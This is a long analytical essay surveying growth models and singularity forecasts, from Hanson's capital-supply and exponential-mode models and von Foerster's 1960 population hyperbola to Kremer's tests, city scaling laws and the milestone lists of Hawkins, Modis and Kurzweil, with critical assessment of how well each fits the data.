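Hanson listed several bottlenecks in his capital-supply paper. Even if producing electricity cost almost nothing, the economy would hardly change at first, because consumers pay mostly for delivery. Computers were getting cheaper quickly, but training people who understood both computers and their uses was not. An input that keeps lagging behind the rest can limit growth throughout the economy. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, co-authored by Charles Jones, applies a similar argument to AI, in which growth depends on essential tasks that remain hard to improve.

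Whether a bottleneck matters this much depends on how easily one input can replace another. Suppose that machines, M, receive 90% of output and human workers, H, 10%, and that both quantities start at 1. In a formula of Hanson's type, M^0.9 × H^0.1, a million times as many machines produce about 250,000 times as much output. In the formula

1/(0.9/M + 0.1/H)

the starting output and shares are the same, but no number of machines can raise output more than tenfold while H stays at 1. Today's shares of output therefore can't show which formula is right.

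One reply is that people remain a bottleneck only in jobs that machines cannot do. An accurate emulation with a good enough robot body could do any human job, so in principle no such jobs would remain. This is a better answer than Hanson's variant with human-only jobs, where growth stays fast partly because his formula lets machines make up for scarce people. Land, energy and the time that physical processes take would still limit a workforce of emulations alone.

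### Who owns the machines

In Hanson's model, human workers lose nearly all their wages, but he thought people could still become much richer if they kept a constant share of the world's capital. An Econlib post about a conversation with him describes a likely outcome in which machines earn only their subsistence and a small minority of humans consume far more.

This is true on average, but many people own very little. If someone gets 99% of their income from wages and 1% from investments that keep pace with Hanson's growing economy, their income falls by almost three quarters during the first five or six years and is still slightly below its starting level after ten. Someone with no investments is left with 1/32 of their former income. The first person's investments keep pace only if they reinvest as large a share of the returns as other owners do.

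In his 1994 essay, Hanson suggested that people prepare by trading part of their future wages for shares in investment funds. If voters demanded help afterwards, he thought governments should tax uploads and compensate the people who had lost out, rather than ban copying. He acknowledged that this would tax poor copies to benefit relatively rich humans, and that political systems often fail to reach deals that would benefit everyone.

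Investors would also depend on the machines continuing to pay them. In the 1998 model, investors recover their money by owning the machine workers or lending to them. Hanson responded to the worry that uploads might refuse to repay and seize other people's capital by pointing out that children could also refuse to repay their student loans. He argued that revolts are rare among groups that live and work together, so he advised against treating uploads as property or taxing them especially heavily. This advice limits the other remedy, taxation, because the taxes would need to replace most human wages.

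## Fits to population, output and city data

In Kremer's model, population grows at a rate proportional to its own square. Heinz von Foerster, who worked in cybernetics (the study of self-regulating systems), and two students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, had fitted almost the same curve to world population 33 years earlier at the University of Illinois. They published their result in *Science* in November 1960, and the article's title included the date on which the curve becomes infinite, Friday, 13 November 2026.

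They reasoned that fruit flies in a bottle compete for food, so crowding slows their growth. People can communicate and form coalitions against nature, and larger coalitions may be more effective. The growth rate of a human population might therefore rise with its size, N. They made the rate proportional to N^(1/k) and estimated k from the data. In the notation used so far, the growth exponent φ is 1 + 1/k.

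The data were 24 published estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10^11/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. With k = 0.99, φ is 2.01. The typical error of the curve was about 7%, and the authors put an uncertainty of 5.5 years on the date.

| Date | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
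| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
| 1 October 2026 | 1,400 | 8.3 |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 |

According to Johansen and Sornette, the world population reached three billion in 1960, four billion in 1974, five billion in 1987 and six billion in 1999. The United Nations estimate for 2024 is 8.2 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. The table's values for 1975, 2000 and 2020 are interpolated between these figures, and its latest value comes from Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

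The forecast has clearly failed, although the range of 5.5 years does not end until 2032. Even with the date of infinite population moved to the end of that range and the other constants unchanged, the curve would give 33 billion people in November 2026. The range only measured how precisely the 24 estimates fixed the date, assuming that the curve was correct and would continue to hold.

Von Foerster may not have minded. He had trained as a magician, and 13 November was his birthday. MacEachern's *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* uses von Foerster's archived papers to show how the deadpan style confused even him. He wrote a withering reply to a letter in *Science* before learning that the letter was a joke. But the data and the fit were real, and the article openly stated that population would approach infinity if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

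### Thirty years ahead of the curve

Demographers objected at once. The demographer Harold Dorn wrote in 1962 that events would prove the forecast unreliable in record time, as The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) recounts. But population stayed above the curve for about three decades. The historian Alan MacEachern writes that it fell below the curve around 1993, in an essay republished as SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026).

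The growth rate had stopped following the curve much earlier. The next table compares average yearly growth over the time it took to add each billion people.

| Period | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–1974 | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1974–1987 | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 1987–1999 | 3.0% | 1.5% |

In the 1960s, population grew faster than the formula predicted and moved ahead of the formula's total. The actual growth rate then fell while the formula's rate kept rising, but the formula's total did not catch up until the 1990s. Anyone who looked only at population totals in 1985 would have thought the forecast was very accurate.

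The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". Johansen and Sornette put the peak in world population growth at 2.1%, in 1970. Other estimates put it in the early 1960s, and IBTimes UK gives 2.3% in 1963.

Some slowdown was inevitable. With k so close to 1, each doubling takes about half of the time left before the population becomes infinite, so by the middle of 2025 the population would have needed to double in nine months, the length of a pregnancy. But births slowed long before biology required it. Von Foerster and his students had proposed halving the birth rate to avoid infinite growth, and MacEachern notes that the global rate is now slightly less than half of what it was in 1960. Food did not run out, so the theory was right that people could overcome that limit, but it wrongly assumed that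 more capable societies would keep having more children.

### Kapitza's repair

The physicist Sergey Kapitza thought the hyperbola needed only a small correction. In his model, as Sandberg describes it, growth still depends on the square of population, but people can reproduce only so fast. Population therefore never becomes infinite, and the number of people added each year peaks in 2000, the curve's inflexion point.

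A hyperbola C/(T − t) grows by C/(T − t)² people a year. Kapitza added a constant to the denominator:

N′ = C/[(T − t)² + τ²]

Here τ is a time typical of human life, roughly 45 years. Centuries before T, τ² makes almost no difference. At T, growth is C/τ² instead of infinite, and afterwards it declines in the same way as it rose. The solution is

N = (C/τ)[π/2 + arctan((t − T)/τ)]

which levels off at πC/τ, with half of that number reached at T.

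With T = 2000, τ = 45 years and C = 180 billion (close to the constant in the 1960 formula), such a curve gives 3.4 billion people in 1960, 4.3 billion in 1975, 6.3 billion in 2000, 8.0 billion in 2020 and 8.4 billion in November 2026. Its largest yearly increase is 89 million, while the actual increase averaged 83 million a year from 1987 to 1999 and 88 million from 1999 to 2024.

These are good matches, but anyone choosing the constants now has the benefit of hindsight. The curve also slows too late. Its percentage growth rate peaks at 1.6% in about 1981, whereas the actual rate peaked earlier and higher. The curve keeps rising towards 12.6 billion, while the United Nations projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then a slight decline, according to IBTimes UK.

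Kapitza's constant describes a slowdown in population growth without explaining it. In Kremer's model, growth slows because prosperity lowers birth rates, so the date of the slowdown depends on income, which Kapitza's equation does not include.

### Kremer's two tests

Kremer tested his model on a much longer record, using estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. He calculated the growth rate between each date and the next and compared it with the population at the start of the interval. His model predicts that the growth rate is proportional to population while people remain near subsistence. Sandberg reports that Kremer found this proportionality over most of history.

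Three of his figures show the pattern roughly. Population rose from about 125,000 in one million BC to 4 million in 10,000 BC, an average of 0.00035% a year. It then grew by an average of 0.04% a year, to about 170 million in the year 1. The second period began with 32 times as many people as the first, and its growth rate was about a hundred times as high, so the growth rate rose with population but not in strict proportion.

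This test is weaker than it looks because the early growth rates are averages over many thousands of years, calculated from population estimates rather than censuses. Even accurate figures would fit equally well if technological progress accelerated without population growth contributing to it, an alternative that Kremer rejected on other evidence.

Kremer's other test avoids this ambiguity by comparing places at a single date. When the last ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the world into regions that had almost no contact until European ships reconnected them after 1500. The Old World (Europe, Asia and Africa) was the largest, followed by the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, which lies between Tasmania and the Australian mainland. If ideas come from people, the regions with the most land, and so the most people at the start, should have advanced furthest.

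In 1500 the Old World had about 5 people per square kilometre, the Americas about 0.4 and Australia about 0.03. The Americas had farming and cities but lacked much of the Old World's technology, and Australians lived by hunting and gathering. The Tasmanians had a simpler set of tools than the mainland Australians, and the people of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years before.

The order matches Kremer's prediction and would be unlikely if size were irrelevant. But there are only five regions, and they also differed in climate and in domesticable plants and animals. A large continent has more wild species, so land area could have helped through farming as well as through the number of inventors. The test supports the claim that larger connected populations develop more technology. It can't show whether growth rises with population to the power 2, 1.5 or 1.1, and the date of any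 blow-up depends on that exponent.

### Johansen and Sornette's oscillations

Johansen and Sornette looked for the same date in several series. They used United Nations figures for population since the year 0, the economist Brad DeLong's estimates of world output, and stock indices, including a version of the Dow Jones extended back to 1790. All had grown faster than exponentially.

They first tried a plain power law,

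p(t) = A + B(T − t)^z

which becomes infinite at T if z is negative. Fitting it directly was difficult, because many combinations of constants did almost equally well and their errors differed by only a few percent. When they fixed T in advance, the years 2030, 2040 and 2050 all captured the acceleration of population. Later dates suited the recent data better and the early data worse.

With T left free, the best fits were as follows.

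| Series | z | T |
|---|---|---|
| World population | −1.9 | 2078 |
| Dow Jones | −0.27 | 2068 |
| S&P stock index | −1.3 | 2067 |

For population, z = −1.9 means a growth exponent of about 1.5, compared with 2.01 in the 1960 fit, and the population becomes infinite half a century later. A blog post, *End of the world in 2026?*, reports that a date around 2100 also fits the old data reasonably well if the power in the denominator is 1.17 instead of 0.99. The range of 5.5 years given in 1960 therefore greatly understated how much the date can vary and still fit the data.

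Johansen and Sornette then let the exponent be a complex number, β + iω. The real part of (T − t)^(β + iω) is

(T − t)^β cos(ω ln(T − t))

The first factor is the old power law. The cosine adds waves that shorten by a constant ratio as time approaches T. If that ratio is one half, there might be crests 400, 200, 100 and 50 years before T. Physicists find such waves in some models of material failure and black hole formation.

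The waves help to fix the date because they get closer together as it approaches. For example, crests in 1600, 1800 and 1900 would converge on 2000, whatever the height of the curve. With the waves included, Johansen and Sornette concluded that population and the economic series share a critical date of 2052, give or take ten years.

This precision is open to doubt. All three dates in the table lie outside the range 2042 to 2062, so the estimate depends on the waves being real. A wavy curve has more constants to adjust, and Johansen and Sornette acknowledge that an extra degree of freedom is certain to improve the fit. Plagues, wars and recoveries leave bumps in any long series, and a few bumps can look like a shrinking cycle.

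The agreement between the series is also less striking than it seems. DeLong derived much of his early output series from population figures, so the two are not independent. Johansen and Sornette fitted the power law to the logarithms of output and stock prices, to reduce the influence of inflation and other drifts. If the logarithm of output becomes infinite as a power of T − t, output itself rises far more steeply than a hyperbola, like Moravec's exp(t/(1 − t)). The population and output fits therefore have different growth laws, although they give the same date.

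Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had already slowed. They interpreted its peak in 1970 as the start of the transition, smoothed by friction and the finite size of the world. The peak came about 80 years before their date for the singularity, a gap equal to 4% of the two thousand years they studied. This interpretation is possible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because either continued acceleration or a slowdown would support it. Johansen and Sornette expected the present era to end irreversibly, and thought familiar kinds of innovation could not postpone this because innovation helps bring the singularity about.

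### Hanson's three modes

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Hanson fitted about two million years of estimated world output with a few periods of steady exponential growth, separated by rapid changes.

| Mode | Doubling time of output | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |

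The 6.3-year doubling time for industry corresponds to growth of nearly 12% a year, much more than the world economy has sustained. It is this short because Hanson's formula includes constants for how easily one mode can replace another, rather than simply adding the three exponentials. In the best fit, industry works alongside farming more than it replaces it, so the last changeover is gradual and output would approach the 6.3-year doubling time only once the change was complete.

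According to Sandberg, each changeover took less time than output had taken to double under the old mode. Hanson suggested that another changeover might follow. If the next mode were faster by a similar factor, output would double every nine to sixteen days. If each mode lasts for about the same number of doublings, the change would come in the twenty-first century. Both estimates extrapolate from only two changeovers, and the curve shows no sign of a coming changeover because a new mode is too small to notice until shortly before it takes over.

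Hanson also tried a hyperbola and found that it fitted worse. However, a better fit is less impressive when the formula has more constants to adjust. A hyperbola needs only two, or three if its power can vary. The three-mode version has eight, the same number as the plain sum of four exponentials he had compared it with, which needs four starting sizes and four growth rates.

### Why both readings fit

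A hyperbola and a series of exponential modes sound like opposite accounts of history. Mathematically they are close relatives, because

1/(T − t) = ∫ e^(−s(T − t)) ds, taken over every s from 0 to infinity

Each term in the integral is an exponential that grows at the rate s, so a hyperbola is a sum of exponentials with every possible growth rate. Early on, only the slow exponentials are large enough to matter, and then faster and faster ones dominate.

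A few modes can approximate the whole integral for a long time. The next table compares a hyperbola with the sum of four exponentials, which grow at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% a year.

| Years before the blow-up | Hyperbola | Four exponentials |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 3.2 |
| 300 | 10 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 30 | 32 |
| 30 | 100 | 93 |
| 10 | 300 | 324 |
| 0 | infinite | 767 |

The two curves differ by less than 15% for three thousand years and are still close ten years before the end. Then one becomes infinite, while the other settles into growth of 10% a year.

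Hanson's modes are further apart than these, separated by factors of more than a hundred. A plain sum of modes a hundredfold apart would rise above and fall below the hyperbola by a factor of about two. Accurate data could reveal these deviations, but the data for the distant past are not accurate enough.

For the year 0, the 1960 formula gives a population of 95 million, Kremer's figures have about 170 million, and Johansen and Sornette cite an estimate of 300 million. If the 1960 fit had used the 300 million estimate, that error alone would have raised its typical error to about 14%, double the reported 7%, so von Foerster and his students must have used much lower estimates for antiquity. With 300 million people in the year 0 and 600 million after 1600, growth averaged only 0.04% a year for sixteen centuries, during which Johansen and Sornette describe periods of growth followed by periods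 of decline. That looks more like a long, slow growth mode than a steady acceleration.

Estimates of early output are even less reliable than those of population, because researchers have to multiply an uncertain population by a guess at income per person. If they assume that income per person was constant, the output figures follow the same pattern as the population figures.

In 2020, David Roodman added random shocks to the power law and fitted it to world output since 10,000 BC, which gave a range of possible paths instead of a single date. The median path reached infinity around the middle of the twenty-first century, but growth in recent decades had been slower than his model predicted. Ben Garfinkel, who re-examined the record the same year, thought most figures from before about 1500 were too unreliable to show a smooth acceleration, and that the Industrial Revolution may have been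 a separate change of the kind Hanson describes.

The economist Javier Birchenall returned to the 1960 forecast in *Science* in October 2026. According to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), he points out that the hyperbola was more accurate than the projections of professional demographers, who repeatedly underestimated growth in the 1960s and 1970s. But he adds that someone in 200 BC who extended the trends of the Neolithic, the period when farming began, would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

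Von Foerster and his students had estimated that, with their equation and the evidence of the time, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Birchenall's example suggests that the trend had changed before, so forecasting errors need not shrink so reliably over time. The example is hard to reconcile with a single hyperbola for all of history. It fits Hanson's account better, since growth that sped up with the arrival of farming and then stayed roughly constant would produce this kind of overestimate.

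Recent output growth also fits Hanson's account better than a hyperbola, because it has not clearly accelerated for half a century. Neither account fits population, because its growth rate has fallen by more than half since its peak, whereas an exponential mode would have held it steady.

### Cities with increasing returns

In *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (2007), the physicist Luís Bettencourt and colleagues compared cities of different sizes at the same point in time. They found that many quantities vary as X^β, where X is population, and measured the exponent β for each.

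| Quantity | β | Change per person when city size doubles |
|---|---|---|
| New patents (United States) | 1.27 | +21% |
| Total wages (United States) | 1.12 | +9% |
| Road surface (Germany) | 0.83 | −11% |
| Petrol stations (United States) | 0.77 | −15% |

Wealth and invention have exponents above 1, consistent with increasing returns. Infrastructure has exponents below 1, so a larger city needs less of it per person. Sandberg contrasts cities with animals, whose heart rate and metabolism per gram slow down as size increases.

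Bettencourt and colleagues turned this into an equation for growth. A city obtains resources Y₀X^β. It spends R per inhabitant on maintaining what exists and E on each additional inhabitant. Whatever remains after maintenance pays for growth:

X′ = (Y₀/E)X^β − (R/E)X

If β is below 1, maintenance eventually absorbs all the resources and the city stops growing, much as an animal does. If β is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If β is above 1 and resources exceed maintenance at the start, the surplus increases as the city grows and X becomes infinite in finite time.

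Setting the solution's denominator to zero gives the date. Let m be the share of resources that maintenance takes at the start, which is (R/Y₀)X₀^(1 − β) for a starting size X₀. The blow-up comes after

T = −ln(1 − m)/[(β − 1)(R/E)]

If β is 1.15, R/E is 2% a year and maintenance takes half of the resources, the city initially grows by 2% a year and becomes infinite after 231 years. If maintenance instead takes 80%, the city initially grows by 0.5% a year and becomes infinite after 536 years. If maintenance takes all of the resources, the city's size stays constant, and if it requires more than the city produces, the city shrinks.

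Bettencourt and colleagues argued that any city would run short of resources before reaching infinity, and that growth would then turn into collapse unless an innovation, such as a new source of energy, reset the constants and started another cycle. When maintenance is a small part of the budget, the time available in each cycle is proportional to 1/X₀^(β − 1), where X₀ is now the city's size at the start of that cycle, so a larger city has less time before it needs the next innovation.

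With β = 1.15, if a city starts each cycle ten times larger than the last, each cycle is about 29% shorter than the one before. If the first cycle lasts 100 years, the next three last 71, 50 and 35 years, and the whole infinite series adds up to about 340 years. Innovations therefore prevent a singularity within each cycle, but the sequence of cycles still leads to one in finite time. To reach it, the city would have to produce major innovations at an ever faster rate, and the equation does not generate them.

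### From a comparison to a forecast

The exponents come from comparing different cities in about the same year, but the growth equation uses them to describe how a single city grows over time. This assumes that when a city of one million people reaches two million, it will resemble the cities that have two million today.

Inventors may move to large cities because other inventors are there, which raises the number of patents in those cities and lowers it elsewhere but may hardly change the national total. Companies also tend to put their headquarters in the largest cities, which raises wages there even if the work depends on factories elsewhere.

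Comparing cities in a single year cannot show whether the economy as a whole has the increasing returns that lead to a blow-up. For example, output per person could be proportional to city size to the power 0.15, or to the same power of a city's size relative to the average city. Both rules would give β = 1.15 in one year's data. But if every city doubled in size, output per person would rise by 11% under the first rule and stay the same under the second, so only the first gives the whole economy increasing returns.

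Following the same cities for decades would help, but technology improves everywhere during that time, and a simple before-and-after comparison would count that improvement as an effect of city size. Another problem is that one city can grow quickly by attracting people from others, but all cities together can grow through migration only until the countryside is empty. After that they depend on births, which have not increased with wealth.

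The comparison could also understate the benefits of size. Small towns use inventions from large cities, just as Belgians in Kremer's example use technology from abroad. These inventions raise output in both places, so the difference in output between them does not show that gain.

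## Forecasts from lists of historical milestones

Some forecasters of the singularity use lists of major historical events instead of countable quantities such as population, output or patents. They calculate the time between successive events and extend the pattern into the future. If each gap is a fixed fraction of the one before, infinitely many major events have to happen before a particular date, as with the doublings in Solomonoff's example.

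### Hawkins's mindsteps

The astronomer Gerald Hawkins called his events "mindsteps", by which he meant fundamental shifts in human thinking. Sandberg gives his formula for the year of the nth one:

Mₙ = −30,629 + 98,048(1/4 + 1/4² + ... + 1/4ⁿ)

| Step | Year | Years since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 30,629 BC | |
| 1 | 6117 BC | 24,512 |
| 2 | AD 11 | 6,128 |
| 3 | 1543 | 1,532 |
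| 4 | 1926 | 383 |
| 5 | 2021 | 96 |
| 6 | 2045 | 24 |
| 7 | 2051 | 6 |

Each gap is a quarter of the one before. The sum in brackets approaches 1/3, so the dates converge on about 2053.

Sandberg notes that the formula is based on five data points, presumably the starting year and the four steps up to 1926. Hawkins had three constants to adjust (the starting year, the first gap and the ratio), so the data provide little test of the formula. The forecast also depends heavily on the ratio. The limit would be 2117 if each gap after 1926 were a third of the one before, but around 2022 if each were a fifth.

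The step due in about 2021 is hard to use as a test because the formula doesn't describe the shift it predicts or state a margin of error. Candidates could include the mRNA vaccines, the James Webb Space Telescope and the language models that became popular soon afterwards. Any event between 1974 and 2033 is closer to this step than to its neighbours, and that period also includes the personal computer and the World Wide Web. Historians may also need decades to agree on what mattered. Most astronomers of Copernicus's time did not accept the Sun-centred astronomy he published in 1543.

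Hawkins's formula lacks a criterion needed to confirm or refute the 2021 step. The end of the series is easier to refute because it requires infinitely many shifts in human thinking during 2053, and their absence would be obvious.

### Modis's thirteen lists

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis used far more data. He began with 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues, but critics suspected bias in the choice. For *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis 2002), he therefore collected lists by other people, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, the American Museum of Natural History and the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer. He added a list of his own, which made thirteen lists with 302 dates from the Big Bang to the Internet. He grouped the dates into 28 clusters and took the peak of each as the date of a "canonical" milestone.

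To turn dates into a growth curve, he defined

importance = complexity added × time until the next milestone

and assumed that all the milestones were equally important. A milestone followed by another after 50 years then adds twice as much complexity as one followed by another after 100 years. Modis never measured complexity separately, so its growth in his graphs is just the shrinking of the gaps in another form.

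He also assumed that one law had governed this growth since the Big Bang, which he called a bold hypothesis. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, reports that development in the early universe instead slowed down for a few billion years.

Modis plotted complexity against milestone number instead of date, and fitted two curves. In the exponential fit, each milestone adds 2.13 times as much complexity as the one before, so the time between milestones shrinks to 47% of the previous gap at each step. Complexity therefore grows exponentially with milestone number but hyperbolically in calendar time, becoming infinite at a finite date.

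In the logistic fit, the complexity added per milestone follows a bell-shaped curve that peaks around 1990, after which milestones become rarer again. Modis gave this fit a confidence level of 70%, compared with 30% for the exponential fit. He also thought common sense favoured it, because the exponential would pack all future milestones into the next 26 years. He inferred from the symmetry of the logistic curve that the universe was about halfway through its life.

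The next table compares the most recent gaps between his milestones with the gaps that his two fitted equations give.

| From | To | Actual gap | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance | Industrial Revolution | 316 years | 276 | 210 |
| Industrial Revolution | Modern physics, cars, aircraft | 123 | 130 | 108 |
| Modern physics, cars, aircraft | DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 61 | 62 |
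| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | Internet, human genome | 45 | 29 | 42 |
| Internet, human genome | Next milestone | unknown in 2002 | 13 | 38 |

In these rows, the logistic curve is better only for the 45-year gap before the Internet. That gap depends largely on Modis's own judgment, because only one other list, Sagan's, covered the twentieth century. If he had counted the personal computer, around 1975, as an equal milestone, the gap would have split into gaps of 25 and 20 years, which are closer to the exponential's 29 and 13 than to the logistic's 42 and 38.

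### Kurzweil's plot and Modis's reply

Kurzweil plotted the same milestones and saw continuing acceleration. According to Sandberg, he concluded that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade. The graphs are in the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Sandberg cites Kurzweil's 2001 essay for the plot, but that essay predates Modis's article.

This figure is hard to derive from the milestones. A rate that doubles every decade rises a thousandfold in a century. In Modis's set, the gap starting with the Industrial Revolution is 123 years and the gap starting around 1950 is 45 years, so the rate rose less than threefold in over 170 years.

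*The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006) attacked both the data, which were Modis's own, and the reasoning. Boyer had supplied his list without dates, so Modis had added them. Another list consisted of Modis's own guesses, and the other twelve lists had heavily biased both. A third list came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Kurzweil had then added Modis's average of thirteen lists as if it were another list, and claimed fifteen independent sources.

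Modis's other objection was that nothing in nature grows exponentially forever. Kurzweil agreed that his curves would level off, but expected this to happen long after the singularity. He also placed the present near the "knee" of the curve, where growth starts to look explosive. Modis pointed out that an exponential has no knee, since the apparent bend moves when someone changes the vertical scale. He still estimated where people would see one on the S-shaped curves for world population, American oil production and the number of transistors on a chip. He put the knees at between 3% and 28% of each curve's ceiling, and concluded that less than a hundredfold increase remained.

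Modis's criticism of the data is convincing, but his estimate of the ceiling is much weaker. It depends on knees chosen by eye, and a logistic curve fitted to early data is a poor guide to where growth will stop. His own population fits show this. The one for the twentieth century levels off at 9 billion people, while another, in Modis (2012), *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, uses data from the year 0 to 2000 and levels off at 1,750 billion.

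By 2006 Modis no longer put much weight on the slightly better fit of his logistic curve, because there were "too many uncertainties involved to take these fits seriously". *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* likewise states that his series could be the first half of a logistic curve or the approach to a singularity.

### The dates Modis gave

In 2002, Modis expected the next three milestones around 2038, 2083 and 2152. His 2012 chapter used the same curve but moved them to 2033, 2078 and 2146, because he counted from the Internet milestone in 1995 instead of from 2000. The exponential fit gave 2009, 2015 and 2018, with a new milestone every six days by 2022.

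About twenty years after the original forecast, Modis's update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* reported that none of the three milestones predicted by the exponential fit had appeared. Someone who favoured acceleration could counter with the iPhone (2007), CRISPR gene editing (2012) and the transformer (2017), the design behind today's language models, since no rule excludes them. But the exponential fit has failed, because it requires a milestone every six days in 2022, and nobody could find that many. This doesn't refute Kurzweil's own date for the singularity, 2045.

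The logistic forecast hasn't been exactly right either. The update suggested that the milestone due around 2033 might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, already counts AI as a milestone about as important as the Internet, and expects the next one around 2050 to 2052. If the AI milestone dates from the early 2020s, it came somewhat less than 30 years after the Internet milestone, whereas the logistic curve had predicted 38 years and the exponential 13.

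In 2002 Modis thought that change had been slowing since about 1990. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), he fits a similar bell-shaped curve to milestones from fire to AI and expects that the slowdown may begin soon.

### Crises, physics and energy

Sandberg describes three more attempts of this kind. Laurent Nottale and colleagues argued in 2001 that the main economic crises of Western civilisation come at shrinking intervals and converge on about 2080. Their law has the same kind of shortening waves as Johansen and Sornette's.

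D. J. LePoire (2005) sorted discoveries in physics into subfields such as optics and quantum mechanics, and found that each had grown along a roughly logistic curve. Physics as a whole fitted a larger logistic curve with its midpoint in 1925, which would be its singularity if the term means an inflexion point.

Robert Aunger (2007) listed historical changes in how systems control flows of energy. The gaps between them had shrunk according to a power law, and he expected the next transition to start near 2010 and last 20 to 25 years. But he found that the length of transitions had stopped shrinking during the last century, and concluded that there would be no technological singularity.

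### How memory can create acceleration

People know more about recent events than about distant ones, and recent events may seem more dramatic. Modis raised this problem at the end of his 2012 chapter, after someone told him that Facebook was as important a milestone as the Internet. He wondered whether people a thousand years from now would have heard of either. He wrote that fading memory would be enough to explain the exponential pattern in his milestones.

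Suppose, for example, that one major event happens every ten years and all the events are equally important, so there is no acceleration. People remember only the events of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 years ago, and so on. Three historians with this kind of memory list the events they remember, each in a different year.

| List made in | Latest six events on the list | Gaps in years | Dates converge on |
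|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 680, 840, 920, 960, 980, 990 | 160, 80, 40, 20, 10 | 1000 |
| 1900 | 1580, 1740, 1820, 1860, 1880, 1890 | 160, 80, 40, 20, 10 | 1900 |
| 2000 | 1680, 1840, 1920, 1960, 1980, 1990 | 160, 80, 40, 20, 10 | 2000 |

All three historians find that each gap between milestones is half as long as the one before, and all three conclude that a singularity is due immediately. The last list leaves out 26 of the 32 major events from 1680 to 1990.

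Real lists are less regular, but they also tend to converge near the time they were made. Modis's exponential fit converges about twenty years after he compiled his data. Hawkins's formula, which Sandberg takes from a 2002 book, converges about fifty years after the book appeared. Both gaps are negligible on a scale of tens of thousands or billions of years.

Modis's way of combining lists probably strengthened the effect. He sorted the dates into periods that lengthen going back in time, each chosen to contain one cluster. This favours milestones whose ages fall by a roughly constant ratio. If the ages of 28 milestones fell by a constant ratio from 15.5 billion years to five years, the gaps would shrink by a factor of 2.25 each time. The factor in his exponential fit is 2.13, so nearly the same acceleration would appear whatever the events were.

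Population and output growth also sped up over the long run, so some of the acceleration may be real, but a list of milestones can't show how much.

### Choosing the events and the curve

Adding more lists helps only if their makers chose milestones independently and covered the same span of history. Three of Modis's thirteen lists deal only with the evolution of primates and humans, so they add dates only within the last 60 million years. The lists also give different dates for the same event. One dates the first control of fire by humans or their ancestors to 1.3 million years ago, and another to 230,000 years ago.

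Sagan's list compresses the history of the universe into a single calendar year, in which one second represents about 475 years. For the last 5,000 years he gave roughly one entry per second, so these events are almost evenly spaced. The even spacing comes from the calendar format and is not evidence of steady progress.

Someone who wants a particular trend can easily find events to support it. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann argued that progress had slowed. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aircraft, antibiotics and the computer. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought the inventions of his own lifetime had changed much less. One reader who shared this impression started a list of developments since about 1957. It grew to well over a hundred, from pacemakers to container shipping, and he decided he had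 been wrong. Neither had a rule for how many entries to give a technology, or for how to weigh antibiotics against the mobile phone.

The choice of equation can be biased too. Sandberg warns that people who believe in a certain kind of singularity are more likely to fit models that contain it. Hawkins's formula, for example, has a final date built in. Sceptics can make the same mistake. Modis believed that all natural growth follows S-shaped curves, and growth on any such curve eventually slows.

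### What a better test would need

Researchers could test whether the acceleration is real or an effect of fading memory by separately fitting milestones from histories and encyclopaedias published in, for example, 1850, 1900 and 1950. If memory causes the pattern, the dates in each list should converge near its year of publication, as in the invented example. If the acceleration is real, all the lists should point to roughly the same future date.

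Judging every event after the same delay would also help. Ratings for events of the 1850s could come from books of the 1900s, and ratings for events of the 1950s from books of the 2000s. The people choosing the events should not know which theory they are testing, and the models compared should include a constant rate of events combined with fading memory.

Forecasts also need rules set in advance. To test Modis's date of 2050 to 2052, someone would have to specify now what would count as a milestone, how far from those years it could fall, and who would decide.

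## How small changes in the assumptions alter the results

The models Sandberg surveyed give dates for three kinds of event: a quantity becoming infinite, an S-shaped curve reaching its midpoint, and a new phase of growth beginning.

| Date | Model | What the date means |
|---|---|---|
| 1925 | LePoire, discoveries in physics | Midpoint |
| About 1990 | Modis, historical milestones | Midpoint |
| 2000 | Kapitza, world population | Midpoint |
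| About 2010 | Aunger, control of energy flows | Start of the next transition |
| 2026 | Von Foerster and colleagues, world population | Infinity |
| 2052 | Johansen and Sornette, population and economic series | Infinity |
| About 2053 | Hawkins, mindsteps | Infinity |
| About 2080 | Nottale and colleagues, economic crises | Infinity |
| Twenty-first century | Hanson, world output | Next growth mode |
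| About 2150 | Hanson, supply of capital | Next growth mode |
| 5 to 22 years after machines can do research | Solomonoff, computer research | Infinity |

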